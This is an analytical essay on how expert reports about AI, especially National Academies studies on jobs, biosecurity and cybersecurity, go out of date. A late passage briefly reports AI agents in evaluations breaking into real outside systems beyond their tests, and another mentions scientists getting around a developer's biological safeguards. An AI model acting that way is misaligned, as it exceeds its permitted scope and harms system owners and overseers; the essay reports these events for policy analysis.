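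The committee was also cautious about forecasts. It noted that a widely cited study by Frey and Osborne had put 47% of U.S. employment at high risk of automation, including accounting and bookkeeping. Employment in that group of occupations then grew by 19% in seven years. The committee also acknowledged that the National Academies' previous report, *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017), had not foreseen how quickly language models would spread and had expected fully self-driving cars too soon.

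So the committee advised readers to use "wide error bands" and to plan for several futures. The National Academies' summary describes three. AI could take over more middle-skill work while raising demand for elite experts, it could outcompete people at almost everything, or it could help people with less training do more expert work. The committee also suggested planning for extreme cases that seemed unlikely at the time. This made the report less likely to become outdated, but also harder to use. For example, the finding that AI can either help workers or displace them will be true whatever happens, so a labor ministry can't use it to decide which outcome to prepare for.

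The committee's most specific advice was to track AI's progress and its effects on work in near real time. Government surveys were too slow, and companies such as LinkedIn, Indeed and ADP already held much of the necessary data on vacancies, skills and pay. The committee suggested partnerships to publish summaries of these data, and perhaps a new government-chartered nonprofit to run the system. Blatt (2024) put this advice first in the National Academies' news release, *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*. The advice is a sensible response to the committee's own difficulty, because a public data series, unlike a consensus report, can be updated every month.

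Formally, though, it was not a recommendation. Congress had asked for recommendations, but the statement of task ends with the sentence "It will not provide recommendations." The National Academies and the foundation must have agreed to this, but the reason is not in the public record. The committee listed "opportunities" instead. The summary contains 28, none with a cost or deadline. A congressional aide looking for something to put in a bill would have had to choose among them without help. The pace of AI did not cause this limitation, and a faster study with the same statement of task would have had it too.

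### The findings in 2026

METR's time horizons are a direct check on the committee's claims about AI, but only an indirect check on its claims about jobs. The finding that significant further advances were "highly likely" has held up easily, given how much those horizons have grown. The finding that AI systems are imperfect has also held up, since even the best models still fail at many long tasks. But users now have reason to check several days' worth of a model's work, rather than just its answer to a question as in 2023.

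The committee's judgment that AI was unlikely to outcompete people in nearly all fields "in the near future" is less secure. The committee based it on the limitations of AI, an aging population that would keep labor scarce, and the potential for new kinds of work. The first reason is considerably weaker than it was, at least for software. Time horizons have no bearing on the other two. The judgment therefore depends more today on whether demographics and new work are enough to support it.

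Software development is the clearest case. The committee warned that if, "hypothetically", AI rapidly surpassed people at key programming tasks, the earnings of highly paid workers could fall. AI is now much closer to doing so, but this doesn't mean that programmers' pay has fallen, because the committee also expected the outcome to depend on demographics, institutions and politics. The gap Naam calculated between METR's benchmark and real work is another reason for caution. The committee's conditional warning remains sound, but a ministry would need data on pay and hiring to know whether it is coming true.

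In one finding, the committee reported estimates that AI might double annual productivity growth over the coming decade, from about 1.4% to 3% or more. Only two years have passed, so it is too early to judge a ten-year average. The summary mistakenly gives the same figures for GDP growth, which also rises when people work more hours. US GDP was already growing faster than 1.4% a year when the report came out. The mistake remained after review and more than a year of work following the last meeting, so a long process does not guarantee that plain errors will be caught.

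The finding that governments need better and faster information still seems right, and lawmakers continue to look for it. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner co-chair a task force on AI and the future of work, a partnership between the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness, and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Another co-chair, Chris Malachowsky, co-founded NVIDIA, a connection that the National Academies would have treated as a conflict of interest. The task force issued SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* in May 2026, 18 months after the National Academies released their report on the same subject.

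## Judging which parts of a report have gone out of date

A report rarely goes out of date all at once. In the National Academies' study of AI and work, the argument about scarce expertise still applies to today's models, but another chapter describes a marketplace that OpenAI had closed before the study was published. Anyone deciding in late 2026 whether to rely on a report from 2024 or 2025 therefore has to judge each statement separately. It helps to ask what would make a statement false and how soon that could happen.

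### Four kinds of statement

Descriptions of current systems go out of date fastest. A sentence about the best available model, its price or its test scores can become false whenever a company releases a new model. The rest of the report usually depends little on such sentences, and readers can look up the new figures.

Claims about what AI cannot do are riskier to rely on, because a single successful demonstration can refute them. They also tend to blur the difference between what nobody has shown an AI system doing and what no system could do. A committee that works from published research can establish the first but seldom the second.

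For software tasks, METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how long such a claim will last. Suppose a committee writes that AI cannot complete tasks of length *L* even half the time. If the best models have a horizon of *h*, which doubles every *d* months, the claim will hold for about

months = *d* × log₂(*L*/*h*)

With a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a claim about 40-hour tasks would last two months. A claim about 2,000-hour tasks, roughly a working year, would last about 22 months, which is about as long as a consensus study takes. The formula assumes that the trend continues, and many fields have no comparable measure.

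Findings about institutions and incentives usually last longer, because laws, budgets, staffing and habits seldom change in response to a new model. For example, a finding that an agency has nobody who can test AI systems stays true until the agency hires someone. Politics can still change these conditions quickly.

A recommendation to a named body can go out of date because the reasons for it no longer hold, or because the body has lost the task, its budget or its name. A change of name or duties is easier to deal with, because a reader can find out which office now does the work.

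| Kind of statement | What puts it out of date | Rough lifetime | How to use an old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of current systems | A new model | Months | Look up the current figure |
| Claim about what AI cannot do | One successful demonstration | Months to years, with a sudden end | Search for later results first |
| Finding about institutions or incentives | A new law, budget or practice | Years | Check for reforms |
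| Recommendation to a named body | New evidence or a reorganization | Often until the government changes | Check the reasons, then find the successor |

### Out of date before release, or after it

A reader can work out what, if anything, the committee could have done about an outdated statement by comparing three dates: the event that made the statement wrong, the evidence cut-off (the last date from which the committee took evidence) and the report's release. If the event came before the cut-off, the committee missed it. If it came between the cut-off and the release, a faster review or a last check of the text could have kept the statement from being out of date at release. If it came after the release, a faster study would only have given readers longer to use the statement while it was true.

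A sponsor who sees many errors from the months before a report's release should ask the academy about review and editing. If most of the errors come from later events, the sponsor would do better to pay for an update.

### A report that outlived its commissioning order

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is a good test case because some of it went out of date before release and some soon afterwards. This consensus study examines whether AI tools trained on biological data could help someone create a dangerous virus or toxin, and how such tools could help defend against one.

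President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), a broad order on AI, on October 30, 2023. The National Academies' project page describes the study as "directed by the President" in that order and lists the Department of Defense as its sponsor. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and confirmed this to Congress in March in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The National Academies announced the finished report in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) on March 14, 53 days after the revocation.

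The study was not especially slow. Its sponsors briefed the committee in June 2024, and the report came out less than nine months later. The committee held its last public meeting on October 1, but the references in the report's chapter on biological design include a document accessed on January 6, 2025, so the text was still open to changes two weeks before the revocation.

The published version does not reflect the change of policy. In the National Academies' chapter on biosecurity, the committee describes the order's directives in the present tense. Its introduction also has a long table of tasks from Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. When Trump revoked the order, he also began a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda and asked for a list within 45 days of those to rescind. The list was due a week before the report came out. A dated note at the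 front could have warned readers about the revocation and the review without reopening the committee's conclusions.

The order was the political reason for the study, but its revocation did not affect the study's findings on biology. An official who discarded the report because the order had been revoked would have lost a technical assessment that was still about as good as it had been in January.

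### What the committee wrote about designing viruses

The committee considered three uses of AI, in increasing order of difficulty. It judged that existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, which would probably threaten only a local area. It thought tools might help predict some features of an existing pathogen, but were limited by poor data and the complexity of infection.

On the hardest task, the National Academies' summary states that no available tool "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo." The committee added that it knew of no datasets suitable for training such a tool.

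The formal conclusion in the design chapter is narrower. The committee wrote that AI tools "currently cannot be used to de novo design and subsequently build" complex systems that replicate as "transmissible biological agents with epidemic or pandemic potential." Its reasons were that scientists do not understand well enough what makes a pathogen virulent and that they lack good data. A tool that helped produce a new virus would contradict this conclusion only if the virus could spread and cause an epidemic.

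The meaning of "de novo" matters too. Late in the same chapter, the committee explains it as design "without a preexisting example of a design to work from". The summary uses the term without that explanation, so anyone who reads only the summary could reasonably think it covers any virus with a new genome.

### The result that came six months later

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, released a preprint called *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used AI models trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and reported the first viable ones designed this way. *Science* published the final version in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll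 and colleagues. It describes 16 working phages.

The researchers used a much-studied phage as a template. According to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they also deliberately kept viruses that infect people out of the training data. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, described the results as "novel variants" of the phage in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

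The phage work was not de novo design by the committee's definition, because the researchers had an example to work from. It also did not contradict the formal conclusion, since the phages infect bacteria and pose no threat of a human epidemic. Both statements were also about what tools could do at the time, not forecasts, so it would be a mistake to score either as a failed prediction.

A sentence in one of the chapter's captions is now out of date. It says of the hurdles to designing a replicating pathogen, "To date, AI has not been able to address hurdles other than designing molecules." Six months after the report's release, AI had helped produce whole genomes that replicated, at least for a simple virus of bacteria. The summary's remark about training data also looks too broad. It may still be true if it referred only to viruses that could cause a pandemic, but the phage work counts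 against it as a claim about all viruses, because the researchers trained their models on more than two million phage genomes.

A critic could say that this reading is too generous. Most officials do not check how a committee defined "de novo". They would have concluded that AI was a long way from designing any complete virus, which was wrong within months. The committee encouraged that impression by writing that designing viruses from the bottom up with protein-design models was "far beyond" existing tools. The statement is still literally defensible because the phage researchers used whole-genome models instead, but that difference would not have mattered to a reader who wanted to know how soon to prepare.

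The committee was close to the relevant research. Brian Hie, a co-author of the phage study, wrote the committee's commissioned background paper on AI models, according to the report's front matter. One of the study's two models, Evo 1, had been public since 2024. It may not have been able to design a working phage without the researchers' later refinements, but its availability shows why "no available tool can" is harder to defend than "nobody has yet shown".

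How much the phage result matters for security is a separate question. Samuel King, its lead author, told Live Science (*AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*) that the method takes a lot of expertise and time and does not currently make dangerous uses easier. King has an interest in that view, but the method's low success rate gives it some support. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the researchers tested 285 designs to get their 16 working phages, a success rate of under 6%. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, were more worried about what comes next and argued in *Science* for new oversight. Another expert told Scientific American that nobody has a good sense of how fast this capability is progressing. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the time-horizon calculation that could be used to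 estimate when the committee's remaining limits will be out of date.

### How a dated finding spreads

When the committee wrote "currently", it meant late 2024 or early 2025, but readers tend to take the word to mean the day they are reading. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, presented the report as "new" in February 2026, nearly five months after the preprint. The post said the committee had stated "unequivocally" that no available tool could design a novel functional virus from scratch. It also reprinted the full conclusion, with its qualifications, but the paraphrase dropped the technical term and kept the present tense.

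The National Academies do not revise published reports, so the text does not correct this. In September 2026, Kearney still featured the report among the institution's work on AI safety without mentioning the phage result. Linking to the report is reasonable because much of it is still useful, but anyone who quotes a limit from it should give the report's date.

### The rest of the report

The committee's practical and institutional findings have lasted better. It wrote that AI design still requires laboratory testing, and the many phage designs that failed are consistent with that. It also warned that redesigned toxins might get past the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reported a similar concern from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

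Another durable finding is that safeguards can obstruct the people they are meant to protect. Vaccine researchers told the committee that a restriction on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, delayed their use of it for an mpox vaccine by several weeks. Newer models do not remove this trade-off, because developers still have to distinguish vaccine designers from people with bad intentions.

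The recommendation most affected by politics was the committee's "if-then" strategy, under which the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute would monitor new datasets and AI abilities and respond when particular ones appeared. In June 2025, less than three months after the report's release, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Defense has since begun calling itself the Department of War.

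The task itself is not out of date. CSIS, a Washington policy institute, proposed in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that CAISI lead tests of the most advanced biological design tools. Under a White House policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group from several agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (July 2026). That resembles what the committee wanted, but it does not show that the committee's advice led to the policy.

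| Statement in the life-sciences report | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has got past no hurdle except designing molecules | Description | Out of date six months after release |
| No available tool can design a virus de novo | Limit | The phage result does not contradict it as defined, but it is easy to misread |
| Tools cannot help design and build an agent with pandemic potential | Limit | The phage result does not contradict it |
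| Restrictions on tools can delay legitimate research | Institutions and incentives | Still applies |
| The Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute should develop an if-then strategy | Recommendation | Both names have changed, but the need remains |

The report's scope has also become more limiting. The committee considered general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only as possible assistants for biological tools, but by 2026 these models were a large part of the policy debate. The Congressional Research Service notes, for example, that Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around some of its biological safeguards, though Anthropic did not allege that they meant harm. Officials who need advice on general-purpose models have to look elsewhere, although what the committee said about these models was not wrong.

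### Other academy reports

The most durable part of the life-sciences report is a set of four factors taken from an older report. In *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a National Academies committee proposed judging a new biological technique by how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what resources an attacker would need, and how well others could limit the harm. Seven years later, the AI committee adopted these factors and advised agencies to include them in their continuing evaluations. The factors can stay useful as technology changes because they make no claim about any particular tool, but someone still has to assess each new tool against them using current evidence.

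The Council of Canadian Academies released *Leaps and Boundaries*, on AI in science and engineering, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. Its panel could not have covered researchers' widespread use of chatbots to draft papers, so its account of everyday use is probably out of date. The panel also examined the legal and ethical questions that arise when AI contributes to a discovery, such as who counts as the inventor. The answers depend on legislatures and courts, and better models have made the questions more pressing.

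The main findings of the National Academies' 2023 study of how the US Air Force tests AI have held up. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test and evaluate AI systems, and recommended putting a senior leader in charge of the problem. It also argued for testing throughout a system's life instead of once before delivery. ChatGPT gave the Air Force more to test but did not weaken these conclusions. The committee's discussion of large general-purpose models as an emerging technology went out of date much faster.

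The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, published *Science in the Age of AI* in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release but four months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The report's account of what AI could do therefore soon needed updating. Its warnings that scientists struggle to reproduce results from opaque models, and that companies control much of the necessary computing power, are less dated. Companies still keep many of the best models closed. Someone using any of these reports today could keep most of the institutional analysis and replace most of the technical survey.

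### Drafting a report that lasts

The easiest improvement is to print an evidence cut-off date. Readers of the life-sciences report have to infer one from meeting dates and the access dates for web pages. A committee could instead state at the front that it heard its last outside evidence on October 1, 2024, and give the later date on which it last searched for new AI results. Chapters finished at different times need separate dates. An institution may hesitate to print a cut-off because it makes a report look old on the day it appears, but the date also stops readers from taking "currently" to mean today.

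Statements about what AI tools cannot do need more careful wording. The committee wrote that no tool could design a virus de novo. It could have written, "As of October 2024, we found no published case in which an AI tool designed the complete genome of a virus that then replicated. This includes viruses that infect only bacteria." The phage preprint would have made this version outdated just as quickly, but readers would have known exactly what had changed. A separate sentence could have covered agents with pandemic potential.

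A conditional finding also includes the reason it might stop being true. The committee did this well when it tied its formal conclusion to poor data and a weak understanding of virulence. A reader in 2026 can check whether either has improved, which is much easier than repeating the whole assessment. But a committee can add so many conditions that no event could contradict the finding and no official could act on it.

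The if-then recommendation is the report's best attempt to plan for change. A second post from the University of Virginia, *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), praised it as a practical alternative to broad restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The committee also listed "AI-enabled design of fully replicating infectious agents" among the developments to monitor, and something of that kind appeared within six months.

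But the examples lack numbers. In one, agencies should assess the risk of weapons development if AI models could "predictably generate" a new virus capable of replicating. It is unclear whether the phage result met that condition, because a 6% success rate may not count as predictable and an altered phage may not be new enough. The committee called for measurable thresholds but left agencies to set them. Proposing a success rate, a class of harmless test organisms and an office to do the measuring would have left less room for dispute. A badly chosen number could give false comfort, so a committee should explain its choice and say who may change it.

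The committee also expected new datasets to give the earliest warning of new abilities, which was sensible because AlphaFold had depended on decades of protein data. For phages, however, the genomes already existed, and researchers did something new with them. Watching only for new datasets would have given little warning, so a committee should also ask for regular tests of the tools.

Recommendations last longer if they name a function as well as an agency. A recommendation addressed to "the office that tests advanced AI models for national security risks, currently the US AI Safety Institute" would still have made sense after the institute changed its name. Congress could also have seen from it which function to preserve in a reorganization.

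Finally, a committee can state in its report what should trigger an update. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, publishes a new scan of AI and biology every few months. In its spring 2026 edition, it described steady, incremental progress since the previous one. An academy that cannot keep to that schedule could commit to a short reassessment whenever an independent laboratory confirms a result the committee described as out of reach. The reassessment would have to be a new document with its own authors and review. The sponsor could include it as an option in the original contract, so that work could start without another round of procurement.

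## Using a rapid expert consultation

The National Academies already have a format that suits a short reassessment, the rapid expert consultation. They created it in March 2020 to answer the government's questions about COVID-19 and published the first one three days after the responsible committee first met. In June 2026 they published one on AI and cybersecurity. The format is fast mainly because the authors answer a smaller question and the institution commits itself to less.

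### How the procedure saves time

A rapid consultation shortens or avoids the steps that take up most of a consensus study.

The question has to be narrow enough for experts to answer from existing research. The consultation of March 15, 2020, addressed two questions: how long the coronavirus survives on surfaces, and how long an infected person takes to develop symptoms. A committee studying pandemic policy as a whole would have needed months just to hear from the people affected.

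A narrow question needs only a few authors. Three people wrote the 2026 consultation, so there were far fewer schedules to coordinate than on a consensus committee. Staff help with the research and writing, which matters because the authors have other jobs.

Outside experts still review the draft, and an overseer checks that the authors have considered the comments. Review is faster because the text is shorter and the reviewers agree to work quickly. The authors also make no policy recommendations, so they don't have to agree on what a government should spend or forbid, which people often disagree about even when they accept the same evidence.

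### Eleven consultations in four weeks

As the pandemic took hold in early 2020, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the federal health department's preparedness office asked the National Academies for advice. The Academies set up a standing committee, a group that stays in place to handle a series of questions. Harvey Fineberg, president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, chaired the committee, which eventually had 27 members.

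*Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases Provides Rapid Response to Government* (Kearney, 2020) lists the consultations that followed the committee's first meeting on March 11. On March 14, the committee published one on reports from Italy of severe illness in young adults. By April 8, four weeks after the first meeting, it had published 11, on subjects that included social distancing, fabric masks and laboratory tests.

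One of the 11 consultations was an update, published on March 27, 12 days after the committee's original answer about surfaces and symptoms, with more data and caveats. Updating a consultation of a few pages takes much less work than starting another consensus study, and this may be the format's most useful feature for a subject like AI.

In a preface to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*, which collects the texts, Fineberg called each one a snapshot of what was known at the time. He credited the speed to experts who helped whenever asked, reviewers who responded quickly and staff who worked "literally day and night".

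That pace is hard to sustain. The National Academies' report on the committee's first year, *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* (2022), lists only four more consultations between April 8, 2020 and the end of January 2021. Fineberg had expected the urgent early questions to give way to ones that would take weeks or months to answer. For two larger subjects, reopening schools and tracking the virus's genome, the committee released short consensus studies instead.

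The pandemic consultations also had more institutional backing than current ones do. In 2020 the authors and the National Academies shared responsibility for the content. For the 2026 cybersecurity consultation, responsibility rested "entirely with the individual authors", according to the National Academies' acknowledgments. The National Academies' project list classes a recent bird flu consultation as an "Individually-Authored Product". Officials who remember the attention the 2020 consultations received should not assume that a new one has the same backing.

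### Extending the format to local officials

The standing committee specialized mainly in medicine and public health, but governors, mayors and university presidents also wanted to know how to encourage distancing or explain risks to a frightened public. In May 2020 the National Academies set up the Societal Experts Action Network to answer these questions, with money from the National Science Foundation and two private foundations. Its co-chairs, Robert Groves and Mary Bassett, and two of its staff described the work in Issues in Science and Technology (2023).

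The network collected questions through bodies such as the National Association of Counties and the National League of Cities. It prioritized what officials needed over what researchers considered most important. Staff then asked the network's research organizations whether existing studies answered the question. If so, a team of social scientists who were willing to drop their other work helped write up the answer.

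The network produced 18 consultations in three years, each taking four to eight weeks. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best AI models grows by only about 20% to 40% over four to eight weeks. A consultation's description of current models could still miss a new release, but the question it addresses would rarely become obsolete.

The four to eight weeks probably cover only producing the text. Universities and a foundation asked the network about COVID-19 testing in the summer of 2020. The National Academies' governing board approved the work, the network held four webinars in October, and the consultation came out in December. The universities therefore waited three to six months, though they had the answer in time for the spring semester.

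Groves and colleagues give several reasons for the speed. The network already had funding and staff, so it did not have to raise money for each question. It could also use the National Academies' existing volunteers and production systems, and a faster review process. The National Science Foundation was awarding emergency research grants in less than a month instead of the usual 9 to 12 months, so researchers were soon producing relevant evidence.

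The supply of evidence is probably the hardest of these conditions to reproduce for AI. A government can speed up grants, but academics often can't study a new model until its developer gives them access. Until then, there may be little for a consultation to review except the developer's own tests.

### Did officials use them?

Officials clearly wanted some of the answers. The consultation on social distancing, for example, responded to a question from the White House science office. It is harder to establish whether the answers changed what anyone did.

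The network reports that it briefed governors' offices and state and county officials. More than 35,000 people downloaded its reports, over 8,700 attended its webinars, and more than 90 journal articles cited its work. These figures come from the people who ran the network. They measure its reach and don't show that a university or a county changed its plans because of a consultation.

The universities' behavior is better evidence. In 2021 their leaders told the network that they needed somewhere to compare experiences as the pandemic changed. The network arranged a series of conversations, which went well enough that it reconvened the group in the summer of 2023. Busy administrators would have had little reason to return if the earlier work had been useless to them. The network has since moved on to other subjects, including climate change, and the National Academies' *Computing Research,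 Technologies, and Systems Program Area* page lists a series of conversations on AI that the network held with another board.

### Money without a sponsor's contract

Emergency money supported the pandemic consultations, but a permanent version needed its own funding. In April 2025, the National Academies' *NAS Receives $20 Million Gift from Family of Philip Needleman* (2025) announced a source. The gift is split between an existing program for young scientists and a new rapid-response initiative. The initiative is meant to deliver advice in "weeks to a few months", according to the National Academies' *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges* page.

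The fund paid for the cybersecurity consultation, so the institution had no agency contract to negotiate. But the lack of a contract can mean that no official is waiting for the answer. The statement of task mentions only "growing interest" in the subject and names no agency that requested the work. The leaders of the Societal Experts Action Network attributed much of their success to answering questions that officials had sent them. An academy with its own money can get some of the same benefit if, before writing the statement of task, it asks a few agencies what they need to know.

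### Who wrote the cybersecurity consultation

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) examined how recent advances in AI change the balance between attackers and defenders. Nadya Bliss directs a national security institute at Arizona State University. Paul England is a consultant and a former Microsoft engineer, and Giovanni Vigna directs an AI and cybersecurity institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

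According to the National Academies' acknowledgments, five staff members helped the three authors with research, editing and writing, and five outside specialists gave input, including people from Google and Texas Cyber Command. Five more experts reviewed the draft. Susan Curry of the University of Iowa oversaw the review, as she had helped to do for the pandemic consultations. The consultation had more reviewers per author than the report on AI and jobs.

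However, the consultation drew on a small group of experts. Two of the reviewers, Hyrum Anderson and Steven Lipner, had co-written works that it cites, and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, who gave input, had co-written at least two others. Experts in a specialized field often review work that cites them. But a consensus committee includes members chosen because they disagree with each other, and three authors can't represent many points of view.

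The task was much broader than those of March 2020. The National Academies' project page lists eight questions, which range from the use of AI to find software flaws to its implications for the workforce, research spending and national strategy. The consultation therefore had to cover a subject about as wide as a consensus study's in some two dozen pages. The task also ruled out "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice", the kind of answer that a consensus study gives.

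### How long it took

The National Academies have not published when the cybersecurity consultation was proposed or when the authors started. The project's code suggests 2025, and the statement of task weakly supports this because it mentions two National Academies studies from that year. The project is very unlikely to have had the Needleman fund's money before the gift of April 2025.

The National Academies' reference list gives better evidence of when people were working on the text. The earliest 2026 access date for a web page is April 17. A dozen pages have an access date of May 4, which looks more like a check of the references than the start of research, so the work may have started earlier. The consultation came out on June 24.

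| Start of the count | Time to release | Growth in the AI time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| First dated trace of work (April 17, 2026) | About 10 weeks | About 1.5 times |
| Last day of 2025, if the code reflects the start | Almost 6 months | About 3 times |
| Announcement of the fund (April 28, 2025) | Almost 14 months | About 15 times |

A code can record when staff opened a file, which may be long before the authors wrote anything. Most likely, staff opened the file in 2025 and the authors did most of the writing in the first half of 2026. If so, the writing met the initiative's target of "a few months", but the project as a whole may not have. Even by the longest possible count, the project took less time than an average consensus study, though many times longer than the three days of March 2020.

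### What the authors concluded

The consultation predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Defenders have to protect everything all the time against attackers who need to find only one weakness. AI speeds up the attacker's work, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it or composing a message that tricks an employee. The defender's work is harder to speed up. A faster model can draft a fix in minutes, but someone still has to confirm that the alert is real, coordinate with other teams and test the fix so that it doesn't break a system that a hospital or a power company depends on.

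The rapid expert consultation suggests that over a longer period the advantage could move to defenders, who can see inside their own systems. Many organizations now check their security only from time to time. The consultation describes a future in which AI tools continuously look for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders, all working from the same up-to-date picture of the system. Attackers would find it hard to get an equally good view. But this depends on investment, better incentives and cooperation between companies and governments.

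The near-term argument assumes that attackers and defenders have similar tools. Governments and companies can try to prevent this parity by restricting the most capable models. The authors think such restrictions could delay attackers' access but doubt they would last, because comparable models, including ones anybody can download, spread through other channels. The authors put more weight on making systems resilient.

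These judgments don't depend on any particular model, so they should outlast the examples in the text. They are also hard to test. The authors acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends, and they don't define the near or the longer term in years. Asked in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* how long the attackers' advantage would last, Bliss answered that it depended on coordination, incentives and investment. A minister deciding whether to fund a two-year or a ten-year program would need a more definite answer.

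The National Academies' text is also inconsistent about one of the measures that might buy time. The executive summary lists limiting the distribution of models, which concerns who can obtain them. The concluding remarks instead list limiting distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. The authors may have meant both, but a ministry would need different rules for each.

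### Events before and after the release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software first. Bliss told ASU News that this happened "right while we were developing our rapid expert consultation."

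The authors had time to take Mythos into account. They cite Anthropic's page on Project Glasswing, and their newest dated source is a *Financial Times* article of June 2 about Anthropic's plan to extend access to more than 15 countries. Later events came too late for the text or do not appear in its references:

| Date in 2026 | Event | In the consultation? |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | Yes |
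| June 2 | The *Financial Times* reports plans for wider access | Yes, as the newest dated source |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use | Not in the references |
| June 22 | The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries issue a warning about AI | Not in the references |
| June 24 | The National Academies release the consultation | |
| From July | Companies disclose that their AI models broke into outside systems | Too late |

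The rapid expert consultation came out 22 days after its newest dated source. By the same rough measure, the gap was 67 days for the consensus study on AI in the life sciences and 112 days for the one on AI and jobs. A shorter review and production process kept the evidence fresher, but it didn't prevent surprises.

The release of Fable 5 fits the authors' doubts about restricting access. Nine weeks after Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organizations, it offered Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The authors had stressed the spread of rival models, but this restriction ended because Anthropic chose to relax it.

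The Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued their warning two days before the consultation was released. The consultation was presumably already in production by then, but it could no longer be the first warning. An official who received both that week had a warning from governments and a longer explanation from independent experts, which can be useful together.

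In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during tests. The consultation could not have covered these events, and its task also had no obvious place for them. The National Academies' introduction describes AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defense and a target, but in the July incidents the models went beyond their tests and attacked systems that nobody had told them were real targets. The consultation did warn of the general danger that errors by autonomous systems could spread through automated work.

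### Faster advice, and the argument over Mythos

Within days of the Mythos announcement, officials at the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and other British bodies were discussing the risk to banks, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In the United States, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of major banks. A text published 11 weeks after the announcement came too late to inform those meetings.

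The academy's consultation also competed with another considered assessment. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported on an early response to Mythos whose contributors included Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, and Chris Inglis, a former national cyber director. Another 70 security executives edited or reviewed it. For an official who wanted prominent names quickly, that document was at least as impressive. The academy's version had a known review procedure, and no vendor or agency was paying its authors for their conclusions.

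A personal blog post, flyingpenguin's *The National Academies Launders Mythos*, harshly attacked the consultation for its handling of company evidence and accused it of repeating Anthropic's marketing. The post describes a chart that shows Mythos scoring 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity skills, and cites a 2025 paper as the source. The paper is older than the model, so if the post describes the chart correctly, the score must have come from somewhere else. The post says Anthropic reported it.

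The blog went too far when it dismissed the model's abilities as a marketing invention. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos and, according to CyberScoop, called it a "step up" from Anthropic's earlier models. The complaint about the source still deserves attention, because a consultation on a new model will often have to use the developer's figures. It would take the authors a few minutes to note beside each figure who measured it. The reference list includes the institute's home page but no separate entry for its Mythos tests.

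### When a consultation is enough

A consultation is enough when an official needs a reviewed account of what experts know and can decide the rest without outside help. Suppose a health ministry is considering giving hospitals less time to install security updates. It has the power to set the deadline, its staff know what hospitals can manage, and it can relax the rule if it proves too strict. The ministry can use the argument that AI shortens the time attackers need, even without a formal recommendation.

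The rapid expert consultation is not enough to support a contested decision that imposes large costs. It suggests that revisiting financial disclosure rules might make cyber risks more visible and that critical sectors might need new regulation. It doesn't specify which companies should disclose what, or estimate the cost. A securities regulator would have to do that work or commission it. Companies opposed to the rule could also correctly point out that the idea came from three security experts, not from the National Academies as an institution.

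The ban on recommendations can confuse readers because the authors still urge action. They end with "Acting responsibly, but acting, is the only viable path." The official news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), opens with the claim that the baseline level of cybersecurity must rise. Bliss told ASU News what the authors were "advocating for". An official can quote all of this, but should attribute it to the authors.

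People who commission a consultation on AI can use the statement of task to prevent several of these problems. They can limit the authors to one or two questions, and ask them to put rough dates on terms such as "near term" and to state the cut-off date for their evidence. They can also ask for a set of policy options with the advantages and disadvantages of each, since describing a choice is different from recommending one.

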